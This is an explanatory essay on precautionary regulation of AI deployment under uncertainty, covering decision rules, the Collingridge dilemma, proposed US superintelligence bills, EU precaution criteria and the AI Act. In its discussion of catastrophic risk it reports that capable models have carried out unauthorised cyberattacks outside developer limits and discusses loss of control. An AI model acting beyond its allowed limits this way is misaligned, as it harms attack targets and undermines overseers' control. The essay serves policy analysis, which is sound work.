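# Precautionary restrictions on AI deployment when effects are uncertain

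## What it means to restrict AI before its effects are known

A precautionary restriction is a limit that a regulator places on a technology before anyone has established what harm, if any, the technology does. It is based on the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. The principle comes from environmental policy. Turner and Hartzell (2004) recount in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that it first appeared in a major way in an international treaty in 1987, when the countries around the North Sea adopted a version of it for pollutants. In AI, the limit usually applies to deployment, which means putting a system to use, whether for the public, for selected customers or inside the company that built it.

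Suppose a company wants to release a new general-purpose model next month. In a trial, hospital clerks using it wrote discharge letters in half the usual time. Those benefits are concrete, and the people who enjoy them are easy to find. There may be no significant harms, or the model may make a rare and dangerous mistake that a trial with two hundred clerks would almost never reveal, or fraudsters may find a use for it that nobody at the company thought of. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage such hazards, people tend to foresee the benefits of an innovation, which arrive soon and go to identifiable buyers, while the harms tend to come late, unforeseen and spread across everyone. The regulator still has to decide next month, and doing nothing is one of the possible decisions.

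### Risk and uncertainty

Much depends on whether the regulator can measure the probability of AI's possible effects. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), sorted judgments of probability into three types. A gambler can work out the odds of a die from general principles, without throwing it. A fire insurer cannot do that, but can count how many houses of a certain type burned down in past years. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because his situation is too unusual for past cases to guide him. Knight used "risk" for chances that can be measured and "uncertainty" for those that cannot.

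The hospital's own use of the new model could well be a matter of risk. If checkers find that it misstates a dose in one letter out of 10,000, and the hospital writes 50,000 letters a year, the hospital should expect about five such errors a year and can weigh them against the hours saved. When millions of strangers use the same model for their own purposes, the effects are uncertain in Knight's sense, because no earlier releases are similar enough to show how likely each effect is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds a worse condition, which it calls ignorance, where the decision-maker cannot even list all the possible outcomes.

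Knight thought that people in the manufacturer's position form an estimate and then a second estimate of how good the first one is. The result looks like a probability, a fraction between zero and one, but it is not based on a count of cases. He also allowed that the boundaries between the types are not sharp, since no case is wholly unique. So a figure such as "a 2% chance of catastrophe" may be a measurement or somebody's considered hunch, and a regulator needs to find out which.

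The difference affects how a decision is calculated. The encyclopedia retells an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying and scientists disagree about whether iron acetate would save it. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the iron's side effects on animals that drink there count as −5.

| | Iron saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
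|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

With probabilities, the problem is simple. Adding iron gains 7 points if the first opinion is right and loses 5 if either of the others is, so it has the higher expected value whenever the first opinion's probability is above 5/12, or about 42%. Without probabilities, the decision-maker needs some other rule. One candidate, maximin, picks the action whose worst result is least bad, which here is doing nothing (−12, against −17 for adding iron). Another, minimax regret, picks the action whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest, which here is adding iron (5 points, against 7 for doing nothing). Both rules have defenders who regard them as the proper expression of precaution, but in this case they lead to opposite choices. A regulator told to "be cautious" under uncertainty therefore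 does not yet know what to do.

### The parts of a precautionary rule

The best-known official wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not ..." to put off cost-effective steps to prevent environmental degradation.

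Turner and Hartzell set out the philosopher Neil Manson's 2002 argument that every version of the principle has the same three parts. A harm condition (Manson calls it a "damage condition") specifies the kind of damage that counts. A knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage. A remedy specifies what should follow when both conditions hold. In Principle 15, the harm is serious or irreversible damage, the required knowledge is less than full scientific certainty, and the remedy is that governments may not use the lack of certainty as a reason to delay.

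Principle 15 is weaker than it sounds. As Turner and Hartzell point out, it rules out only one reason for inaction and doesn't require any action. A government that allows a dangerous activity because a ban would eliminate too many jobs still complies with it.

Changing any of the three parts produces a different rule:

- The harm condition can extend to any injury to health, however small, in which case the rule covers almost every product on sale. It can also shrink to catastrophes, in which case it covers very few.
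- The knowledge condition can be as loose as bare possibility. Manson gave the name "catastrophe principle" to the version that combines this condition with catastrophic harm. A stricter version asks for preliminary evidence that the activity causes the damage. Turner and Hartzell note that if the demand for evidence rises far enough, the rule no longer applies to uncertain cases, which were the reason for having it.
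- The remedy can be anything from a ban to money for research on alternatives. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and arranging in advance to repair it. For the hospital's model these might mean no release, more testing and filtering before release, a cap on the number of users, and a compensation fund.

Precautionary rules for the new model can range from weak to strong. A weak rule would require a developer who has documented evidence of possible serious harm to monitor the model and report the findings. A strong rule would ban deployment as long as anyone can describe a way the model might injure a person. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* treats precaution as a "continuous variable", with strict monitoring and gradual introduction falling between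 ordinary regulation and a ban.

Manson's scheme does not specify who must produce the evidence. This burden of proof can fall on the developer, who must then show that the system is safe, or on the regulator, who must show that it is dangerous. Who bears it matters most when the evidence is thin. If six months of tests on a model are inconclusive, the developer can release it only if the burden is on the regulator. Principle 15 does not allocate the burden, whereas the Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, places it on whoever proposes the activity.

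### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained the problem with waiting for more evidence before regulating. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his line that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* divides this problem into knowledge and control. To manage a hazard, a society has to know what the hazard is, what causes it and what an intervention would achieve. It also needs the power to intervene, which takes technical skill, administrative staff, legal authority and political support. A young technology is still changing, and its effects show only as companies build it into products and other people rearrange their work around it. By then, those companies and people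 have reasons to keep it as it is, which makes it harder to control. The article's clearest example is cars. Countries had millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up.

Control did catch up in that case, though, and the article rejects the dilemma in its absolute form. Regulators can predict the damage from a new factory process if the chemistry of its smoke is familiar. Rare disasters in complicated systems, such as nuclear power and civil aviation, are hard to predict, but regulators have managed them fairly well because a limited number of competent operators run the equipment and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The harder cases involve newly identified causes of harm, harms that depend on how people respond to the technology, or capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI seems to belong with the harder cases,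 for at least the last two reasons.

Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as a reason to give up. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, prefer technologies that tolerate mistakes, and make "corrigible" choices, which people can still correct after discovering an error. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but neglect these remedies.

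Writers on AI have extended Collingridge's dilemma in two directions. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) couples it with the "pacing problem", the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change, and cites work which found that many risks of generative AI came to light only after wide deployment. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI at all, including the spread of computing hardware, continued progress in algorithms and the release of catastrophically dangerous models. He thinks it may be impossible to recognise the point of no return on reaching it. His concern extends beyond the original dilemma, in which late control is expensive and slow, to cases where late control is no longer possible.

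### How a system reaches its users, and how far its effects go

AI systems are deployed in three main forms, and the form partly determines whether late control is expensive or impossible.

A hosted service runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it over the internet. When a hospital clerk asks for a letter, her request goes to the provider and the answer comes back. Because the model stays on the provider's computers, the provider can alter it overnight or switch it off.

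With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. The hospital could install it on its own computers and modify it without asking anybody, and the developer couldn't shut it off.

Internal use means that a company runs a model for its own work, such as writing software, without offering it to outsiders. A rule that takes effect only when a product goes on sale would not cover this use.

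Four further terms describe how much is at stake in a deployment, whatever its form.

Scale is how much a system is used, measured in users, running copies or computation. If a homework helper is used in every school in the country instead of one classroom, an error that would have misled two pupils could mislead many thousands.

Duration is how long a deployment and its effects last before someone can stop them. The effects can outlast the deployment. If a shop tries a chatbot for two weeks and then removes it, customers who received wrong advice about their guarantees may act on that advice for years.

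A deployment's reach is the set of people, places and connected systems it can affect. An assistant that only drafts e-mails for its owner to read has a short reach. If the owner also lets it send e-mails and pay bills from their bank account, it can affect strangers and their money, even though it still has only one user.

Reversibility is how fully people can undo a deployment and its effects, how quickly, and at what cost. If a program sorts photos into the wrong albums, their owner can re-sort them in an evening. If it posts a private photo publicly, the owner can delete the post but not the copies others have already saved.

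Reversibility is the hardest of the four to define. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs in one direction, and he distinguishes two more useful meanings. In the first, a step is irreversible if it destroys flexibility, and it can be worth giving something up now to keep a choice open, as people do when they buy an option. In the second, a loss is irreversible because the thing lost was unique and nothing can replace it. Publishing model weights may be irreversible in the first sense even if it never causes harm. A death caused by a wrong dose is irreversible in the second sense, even if the hospital switches the model off within the hour.

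### Where the positions part

People who accept all of these distinctions still disagree about what the regulator should do next month. Some would withhold the model until its developer has shown that it is safe. Others would allow provisional restrictions, which rest on incomplete evidence and are reviewed as more arrives, if each one passes a legal test such as the criteria the European Commission published in 2000. A third group would let the company deploy the model and would correct any harm afterwards.

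The disagreement turns on five questions:

1. How much evidence of harm should be enough to justify a restriction?
2. If a deployment stays small, short and narrow in reach, how much less urgent does a restriction become?
3. Can a provider really confine a hosted service, or withdraw it once people depend on it?
4. Can anyone contain model weights after their release?
5. Which limits allow verification, that is, a check by someone other than the developer that the developer is keeping to them?

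## The case for withholding AI until it is shown to be safe

The Wingspread statement of 1998 is the best-known version of the demand that a developer prove a system safe before anyone uses it. It puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity rather than on the public. It also calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Thirty-five people drew it up at a three-day meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin.

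Since 1938, American law has required drug makers to show that a new medicine is safe before they sell it. The reasons for placing the burden of proof on the manufacturer apply fairly well to AI. A developer knows more about its model than any regulator does, can pay for tests, and will collect the revenue from a release. If it has to show that the model is safe, it has a reason to investigate open questions, because they delay the release. If the regulator had to show danger instead, the developer would gain by testing little, since every unanswered question would count in favour of release.

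Taken literally, though, the statement covers far too much, because it sets no minimum size for the harm. The hospital's letter-writing model misstates a dose in one letter out of 10,000, so under the Wingspread wording its developer would have to prove it safe, even if clerks make the same mistake three times as often. The position is much stronger if its defenders drop such everyday cases and reverse the burden of proof only for releases that could cause a disaster with no recovery.

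### When the worst case should decide

Maximin, which compares options only by their worst results, has a poor reputation as a general guide to life. Someone who always followed it would never cross a road to collect a prize, because the worst result of crossing is death under a bus. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), accepts this and argues that the rule is still reasonable in special circumstances. He took most of them from John Rawls, who had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and he requires all of them together:

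- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes, or have good reason to distrust the ones they have.
- They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in results that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic, and not just anything a person can imagine.

Hansson's dying lake shows why Gardiner's conditions matter. Maximin recommended doing nothing, which guaranteed only a result no worse than a dead lake. The people who live around the lake presumably care a great deal about saving it, so they don't meet Gardiner's condition about gains, and he would not tell them to follow maximin.

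It is hard to argue that anyone has reliable probabilities for how advanced AI will turn out. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. There are no past cases to count, so his figure is what Knight would call an estimate made under uncertainty, and other informed people give very different ones. Checkers can, however, count the errors made by the hospital's model.

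Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would also easily meet the condition about unacceptable results. In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence) to Russian roulette.

People disagree more about whether the feared outcomes are realistic. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey measured opinion, and most respondents did not share this view. There is now also some evidence from how AI systems behave. The Associated Press reports that the most capable models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Such attacks show that systems can act outside the limits their developers set,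 which is an early step in most accounts of losing control, but they don't show that the later steps would follow. Gardiner doesn't specify how probable an outcome must be to count as "realistic". On a reasonable reading this evidence is enough, but a sceptic could require stronger evidence and still be applying his rule correctly.

The condition about gains causes the most trouble. A society that withholds the next generation of models keeps the present one and everything else it has, so its guaranteed minimum is roughly life as it is now. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with that for a while. A patient with an incurable disease would not be. Defenders of withholding can answer that the gains are only postponed, because a safe version may arrive later, though this doesn't help people who die in the meantime. (The cost of delay is the main argument of those who would deploy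 first.)

Gardiner's conditions therefore support withholding a system that might escape everyone's control, if people can tolerate waiting for its benefits. The hospital's model fails at least two of the conditions, those on probabilities and on the size of the harm, so they don't support withholding it.

### A small chance of ruin, taken many times

Maximin ignores probabilities. Another argument for withholding uses them, and tries to show that even a tiny risk of irrecoverable loss is too much if people keep taking it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, made this argument with Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They call such a loss "ruin". A gambler faces something like it if he must leave the table for good when his money runs out. If every bet carries some chance of wiping him out,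 he will eventually lose everything by continuing to play, however much he wins per bet on average.

If each release of an advanced model carried an independent 0.1% chance of irrecoverable loss, the chance of at least one such loss over 1,000 releases would be about 63% (1 − 0.999^1000). To bring that total down to 1%, developers would have to reduce the chance per release from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. A good early record would provide little reassurance, because even at 0.1% per release there is about a 90% chance that the first 100 releases all go well.

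This result depends heavily on the assumption that the releases are independent, which means that knowing how one turned out would not change anyone's estimate for the next. But the 0.1% could instead reflect doubt about a single fact that all the releases have in common. Each row of the table starts from the same 0.1% for the first release.

| Where the 0.1% comes from | Chance of ruin within 1,000 releases |
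|---|---|
| Each release has its own separate 0.1% chance | about 63% |
| There is a 10% chance that every release carries a 1% danger, and otherwise there is no danger | about 10% |
| There is a 0.1% chance that the technology is deadly from the first release, and otherwise there is no danger | 0.1% |

AI releases are probably not independent. A few companies build the models by similar methods, so the models are likely to share both flaws and safeguards, which would bring the total risk below 63%. The calculation also assumes that the risk per release stays the same. It may rise if each generation is more capable than the last, and a safe record with weaker models would then be poor evidence about stronger ones. It may fall if safety methods improve faster than capabilities. The 63% is therefore an illustration of how small chances add up, not a forecast.

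Taleb and his co-authors reserve the argument for harm that can spread through a whole system and end in total, irreversible loss. In those cases, they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. A car crash falls outside the argument because it does not make other cars crash around the world. By the same test, a model confined to one hospital would not qualify, but a system that could copy itself across connected computers might.

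The argument is weakest when deciding which risks belong in the ruin class. Taleb and his co-authors included genetically modified crops. Two years later, the US National Academies reviewed the research and found no substantiated evidence that the crops then on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Taleb and his co-authors can reply that an absence of observed harm proves little about rare disasters, and that much of their worry was ecological. That reply is valid but limited, because it would protect almost any suspicion from almost any evidence. The arithmetic shows what follows from a real, repeated chance of ruin, but someone still has to show that the chance is real.

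### Banning development or limiting deployment

A limit on deployment lets a company build and test a model but not deploy it, while a ban on development forbids building it at all. Supporters of a development ban argue that a finished model is already a hazard because thieves can copy its weights, its developer may use it internally, and it may do damage during a test. But under such a ban, evidence of safety would have to come from theory and weaker systems, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist.

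The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public firmly supports building it (quoted in the encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban*). The institute is a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, the businessman Richard Branson, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. They go further than the Wingspread group, because a developer with excellent evidence of safety would still have to wait until most scientists accepted it and the public wanted the system.

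In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 would combine a ban on development with limits on deployment. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on September 23, and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently outlaw superintelligence. For advanced but less powerful systems, it would impose a pause followed by a permit scheme.

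The pause would cover systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the government could adjust every year. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach this threshold in about 12 days at full speed. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy any they had not yet released, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place.

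Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that a company would need authorisation to develop or distribute a qualifying model, and then approval to deploy it. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that AI companies would also have to give the head of the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

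The permanent ban's scope depends on the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors narrowed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with their first announcement, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. A strict regulator might have applied that wording to models already on sale. By September 23 the threshold was a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, according to the press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however it performs on ordinary tasks. This criterion reflects the precautionary worry more directly but is harder to test for.

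The bill has not become law. Congressional leaders referred it to committees in both chambers, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Democrats then won the November elections. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, since bills lapse when a Congress ends. Its prospects remain doubtful, because in early December the Associated Press found no clear agreement among lawmakers on what a final AI law should contain, and President Trump's Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licences before release.

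Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would limit deployment without stopping development. The text published by Congress.wiki prohibits anyone from deploying an advanced AI system in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting the bill's requirements for developers, which include supplying detailed information about the system. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. A company could still train such a model and could probably use it internally. This may be enough for someone who mainly fears misuse by customers, but someone who fears that the model itself will get out of control has reason to want the stricter bill.

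### Whether international law already requires action

Governments may vote down such bills, but Druzin and colleagues, three legal scholars in Hong Kong, argue that international law still requires them to act. They regard the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law that binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty about AI, and they argue that it has expanded beyond the environment to cover any threat to humanity's existence. They also rely on the right to life in human rights law, which requires governments both to refrain from killing people and to protect them from being killed by others, including private companies. They conclude that if AI may cause human extinction, governments must regulate its development now, even without certainty that it will.

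Both halves of this argument are open to dispute. In a 1998 case about beef from hormone-treated cattle, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body declined to decide whether the precautionary principle had become a general rule of international law, and lawyers still disagree. The UN Human Rights Committee wrote in 2018 that states' duty under the right to life extends to "reasonably foreseeable" threats. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on whether AI threatens humanity's existence, so a government could deny that extinction by AI is reasonably foreseeable.

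Even if both points are right, they establish only a duty to reduce the risk, which is weaker than a duty to withhold AI until it is shown to be safe. A government that required independent audits and incident reports could claim to be fulfilling the first duty, so the argument is useful mainly against governments that take no measures.

### Sunstein's objection

Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precaution. If a government bans nuclear power because a reactor might melt down, power companies may burn more coal, and the smoke kills people, so the principle forbids the ban too. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the vivid risk and forget the risks of the alternative, which makes the principle seem to give clear advice.

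Withholding AI also carries risks. A hostile government might ignore an international ban and build the dangerous system first, with less care. A disease might kill people whom a better model could have helped doctors save. TechRadar reports that Sanders himself acknowledges AI's value in research and healthcare. More immediately, if his bill bars companies from modifying or fine-tuning a covered system, as The Standard reports, they would seem unable to repair a dangerous flaw discovered during the pause.

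Gardiner would reply by restricting the principle's scope. The principle leads to paralysis only if it counts every harm, however small, and every possibility, however remote, because there is then an objection to every option. He would apply it only when the alternatives to caution could realistically lead to unacceptable disasters and people care little about the gains they would forgo. Slower economic growth is a real drawback of withholding AI, but it is not comparable to extinction, so it doesn't cancel the case for caution. Sunstein takes a similar view in the same book, where he accepts a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for the gravest risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate, as long as regulators also consider the precaution's costs and the risks it creates.

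This reply addresses the ordinary costs of restriction but not the case of the hostile government. If a ban in one country could lead to a catastrophe caused by another country, both options have a terrible worst case, and maximin no longer gives a clear reason to choose the ban.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel requires a remedy to be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that recommends it must not also rule it out. The regulator decides what harm and how much evidence justify action, then applies the same standard to the danger and the remedy. If bare possibility is enough evidence, a ban on advanced AI fails, since anyone can imagine a pandemic that only the banned model would have stopped. The regulator must then require more, perhaps a plausible mechanism with some evidence behind it. Loss of control arguably meets that standard,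 given the unauthorised cyberattacks, while the imagined pandemic probably does not. Among the remedies that pass, Steel prefers the least burdensome.

The threat of a hostile government with a superintelligence is harder to dismiss than the pandemic. There is plenty of evidence that American and Chinese companies are competing, and if one country withdrew, the other could plausibly take the lead. Defenders of a national ban can answer that a system nobody controls is equally dangerous whoever builds it, so each country that stops lowers the risk of ruin. In the earlier calculation, cutting 1,000 independent releases to 500 lowers the total risk from 63% to about 39%. But this helps only if the remaining builders do not speed up or take less care, and critics expect that they would.

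A limit on deploying a particular model therefore passes Steel's test most easily. Keeping one system out of use while its developer gathers evidence creates few new routes to catastrophe and gives up much less than stopping a whole field. A permanent ban on development in a single country is the hardest to justify. A worldwide ban would fare better if governments could verify compliance, which may be why Sanders and Casar would make international agreements a goal of American policy. Gardiner and Steel successfully defend the precautionary principle against the charge that it forbids everything, but their defense means that its supporters can no longer move directly from "this might be catastrophic" to "withhold it". They also have to examine the worst that withholding could bring and hold it to the same standard of evidence.

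## The case for temporary restrictions under a legal test

A regulator who can't show that a new AI model is dangerous may still be able to restrict it, if the restriction passes a legal test and stays open to change. European officials have worked this way for decades with food, medicines and chemicals. They treat such a restriction rather like a court order before a trial, which keeps things as they are while the parties collect evidence and no longer serves its purpose if nobody collects any.

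Defenders of this position only have to argue that AI could cause serious harm, not that it could cause a disaster with no recovery. In exchange, they accept duties that the Wingspread Statement leaves out, above all to choose the mildest measure that works and to keep looking for the missing facts.

### The European Commission's six criteria

The standard account of the test is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, wrote it partly to stop governments from using precaution as a pretext for keeping out foreign goods.

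Officials may invoke the principle only after they have identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can but still cannot determine how large the risk is. A minority opinion among scientists counts if the people who hold it are credible. Officials are not required to act even when these conditions are met. The Commission calls the choice of an acceptable risk "an eminently political responsibility" and accepts that doing nothing is sometimes the right answer.

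Suppose laboratory tests suggest that the new model could help an intruder break into a hospital's computers, but no hospital has reported such a break-in. If the regulator decides to act, six criteria govern what it may do.

Proportionality means fitting the measure to the level of protection society has chosen. Regulators should not aim at zero risk, and they should consider milder options that protect people equally well. If filters on hacking requests would protect hospitals as well as a ban, the regulator has to choose the filters. The regulator can still impose a total ban where nothing else works.

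Non-discrimination requires the regulator to treat comparable cases the same way, wherever the product comes from. If a French and an American model do equally well on the intrusion tests, the regulator can't restrict only the American one. The criterion also forbids treating different cases alike without a reason, so a flat limit on every model above a certain size would need some evidence that larger models tend to be more dangerous.

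Consistency requires comparing a restriction with the rules in similar fields where the science is complete. Hospitals already buy software that searches their networks for weak points, and intruders can buy it too. If the model adds little to what that software can do, it is hard to defend a much harsher rule for the model than for the software.

The regulator must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, over the short and the long term. The comparison isn't only economic, and protecting health takes precedence over money. In the hospital's case, that priority gives little guidance because either decision could affect health. The model might help an intruder shut down a ward, but it might also help the hospital's staff find and repair the weakness first.

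Review means that regulators re-examine the restriction as the science advances. They may keep it as long as the evidence is incomplete and the risk still seems too high. The Commission set no time limit on such restrictions. In its view, a measure is provisional because knowledge may change.

The last criterion concerns who produces the evidence. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must prove their products safe before selling them in the EU. For other products, the regulator may shift the burden of proof to the producer in a particular case, but not for all products and processes, as EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains. The regulator could therefore order the developer to pay for more intrusion tests, but it could not presume every AI model dangerous until proven safe, which is roughly what the Wingspread statement would require.

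The criteria limit how a regulator pursues its goals much more than which goals it chooses, so a government that picks a very high level of protection can justify very strict measures as proportionate to it. The document is also only guidance, and it was written for threats to the environment and to human, animal or plant health. That includes a break-in that disables a hospital's equipment, but anyone who wants to apply the test to a model that sways an election has to argue for extending it.

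### Why a hypothetical risk is not enough

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's Court of First Instance had to decide the minimum evidence a regulator needs to act. Segnana (2002) recounts the case in *The Precautionary Principle*. Farmers were adding an antibiotic called virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. Doctors use closely related antibiotics to treat people. Denmark banned the additive, fearing that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria in humans.

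The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought the data did not justify a ban. Danish authorities then sent the committee results from an experiment on live rats, which offered new evidence that resistance could pass from animals to people. The committee replied that the experiment added nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, nevertheless withdrew its permission for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. Pfizer, the world's only maker of virginiamycin, sued and lost.

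The judges held that a regulator does not need conclusive proof that a risk is real, since waiting for the harm to appear would defeat the purpose of precaution. But they ruled out "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". The regulator needs the best scientific assessment available at the time, from experts who are competent, independent and open about their work. It may overrule its own scientific committee if it gives reasons of at least the same scientific quality as the committee's. The court explained that the committee's members have scientific authority but no democratic mandate to decide which risks the public should bear.

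The court also considered whether the harm could be reversed. It called resistance to antibiotics "a virtually irreversible phenomenon", so the Council could protect drugs that doctors still used very little.

By this standard, a documented test in which the model breaks into a realistic copy of a hospital network would probably support a provisional restriction, but an imagined scenario in which a later model turns against its makers would not. It is less clear how a court would treat evidence from an artificial test or a weaker model. The judges in *Pfizer* accepted evidence from rats about people, which is encouraging for regulators who rely on simulations. But they could do so because biologists knew a good deal about how bacteria exchange resistance. Researchers know much less about how an AI system's behavior in a test carries over to real use.

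The court also does not choose between competing scientific opinions, and it intervenes only when the authorities have made a manifest error. A developer challenging a restriction would probably do better to show that the regulator skipped the scientific assessment than to argue that the regulator drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### A duty to look for the missing evidence

Neither the Communication nor the judgment does much to bring a provisional restriction to an end. International trade law does more. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)* (1994) covers rules on food safety, pests and disease. Normally a country may not maintain such a rule without sufficient scientific evidence. Article 5.7 makes an exception, which has four conditions:

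1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable period.

A government that misses any one of these loses the exception, as the WTO's Appellate Body ruled in a dispute over Japanese fruit imports. Japan had required exporters to test their treatment against the codling moth separately on each variety of fruit, in case it worked on some varieties but not others. Japan made no serious effort to find out whether the variety mattered. The Appellate Body thought this information would have been fairly easy to get, and it ruled against Japan. The time allowed for a review depends on how hard the missing facts are to obtain, so a government can't prolong a restriction by failing to investigate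 questions that are easy to answer.

In 2003, in a case about Japan's restrictions on apple imports, the Appellate Body added that insufficient evidence is different from uncertainty. If twenty sound studies of a disease disagree, the science is uncertain, but there may still be enough evidence for a risk assessment, in which case Article 5.7 doesn't apply. The evidence on a new AI model is usually insufficient in this sense, because hardly anyone outside the company has studied the model.

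The SPS Agreement is a good template for temporary AI restrictions, though it doesn't cover AI itself. Suppose the regulator limits the new model to 50 hospitals. Following Article 5.7, it would list the missing tests, assign someone to run them and announce when it will review the results. After six months, it might lift the cap, keep it or tighten it. If nobody had run the tests by then and the regulator hadn't tried to get them done, it should lift the cap.

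### How the EU AI Act applies the idea to AI

Several articles of the EU's AI Act of 2024 let officials act before anyone has proved harm, though the Act does not appear to name the precautionary principle. That omission may not matter much, because the court that decided *Pfizer* treated precaution as a general principle of EU law two months later in *Artegodan*. Lawyers could therefore invoke it when the Act's wording is unclear.

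| | Who decides | What triggers action | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | EU legislators, in advance | The practice is on the Act's list | A ban |
| Article 79 | National authorities | "Sufficient reason to consider" that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | An evaluation, then correction, withdrawal or recall if the system breaks the rules |
| Article 93 | The Commission | Action is "necessary and appropriate"; for mitigation, also a "serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model |

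Article 5 is the least precautionary of these. Its list includes scoring people by their social behaviour and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, practices whose harm legislators thought they already understood. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, added to the list. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Act prohibits systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, from December 2, 2026. By then the Commission had been investigating such images from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, for most of a year.

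Article 79 applies to individual AI systems. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*, take their definition of risk from EU product law, under which a product presents a risk if it could do unacceptable harm. An authority can start evaluating a system on suspicion, but it needs more than suspicion to remove the system. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79*, the authority orders corrections if it finds that the system breaks the Act, and imposes provisional restrictions if the operator does not make them. Article 82 separately covers high-risk systems that are dangerous even though they comply with the Act.

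The Commission has its own powers over general-purpose models, but it must use weaker ones before it can use the strongest, which are in Article 93. It can first demand documents and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that providers must then give it access, including to source code, or face fines.

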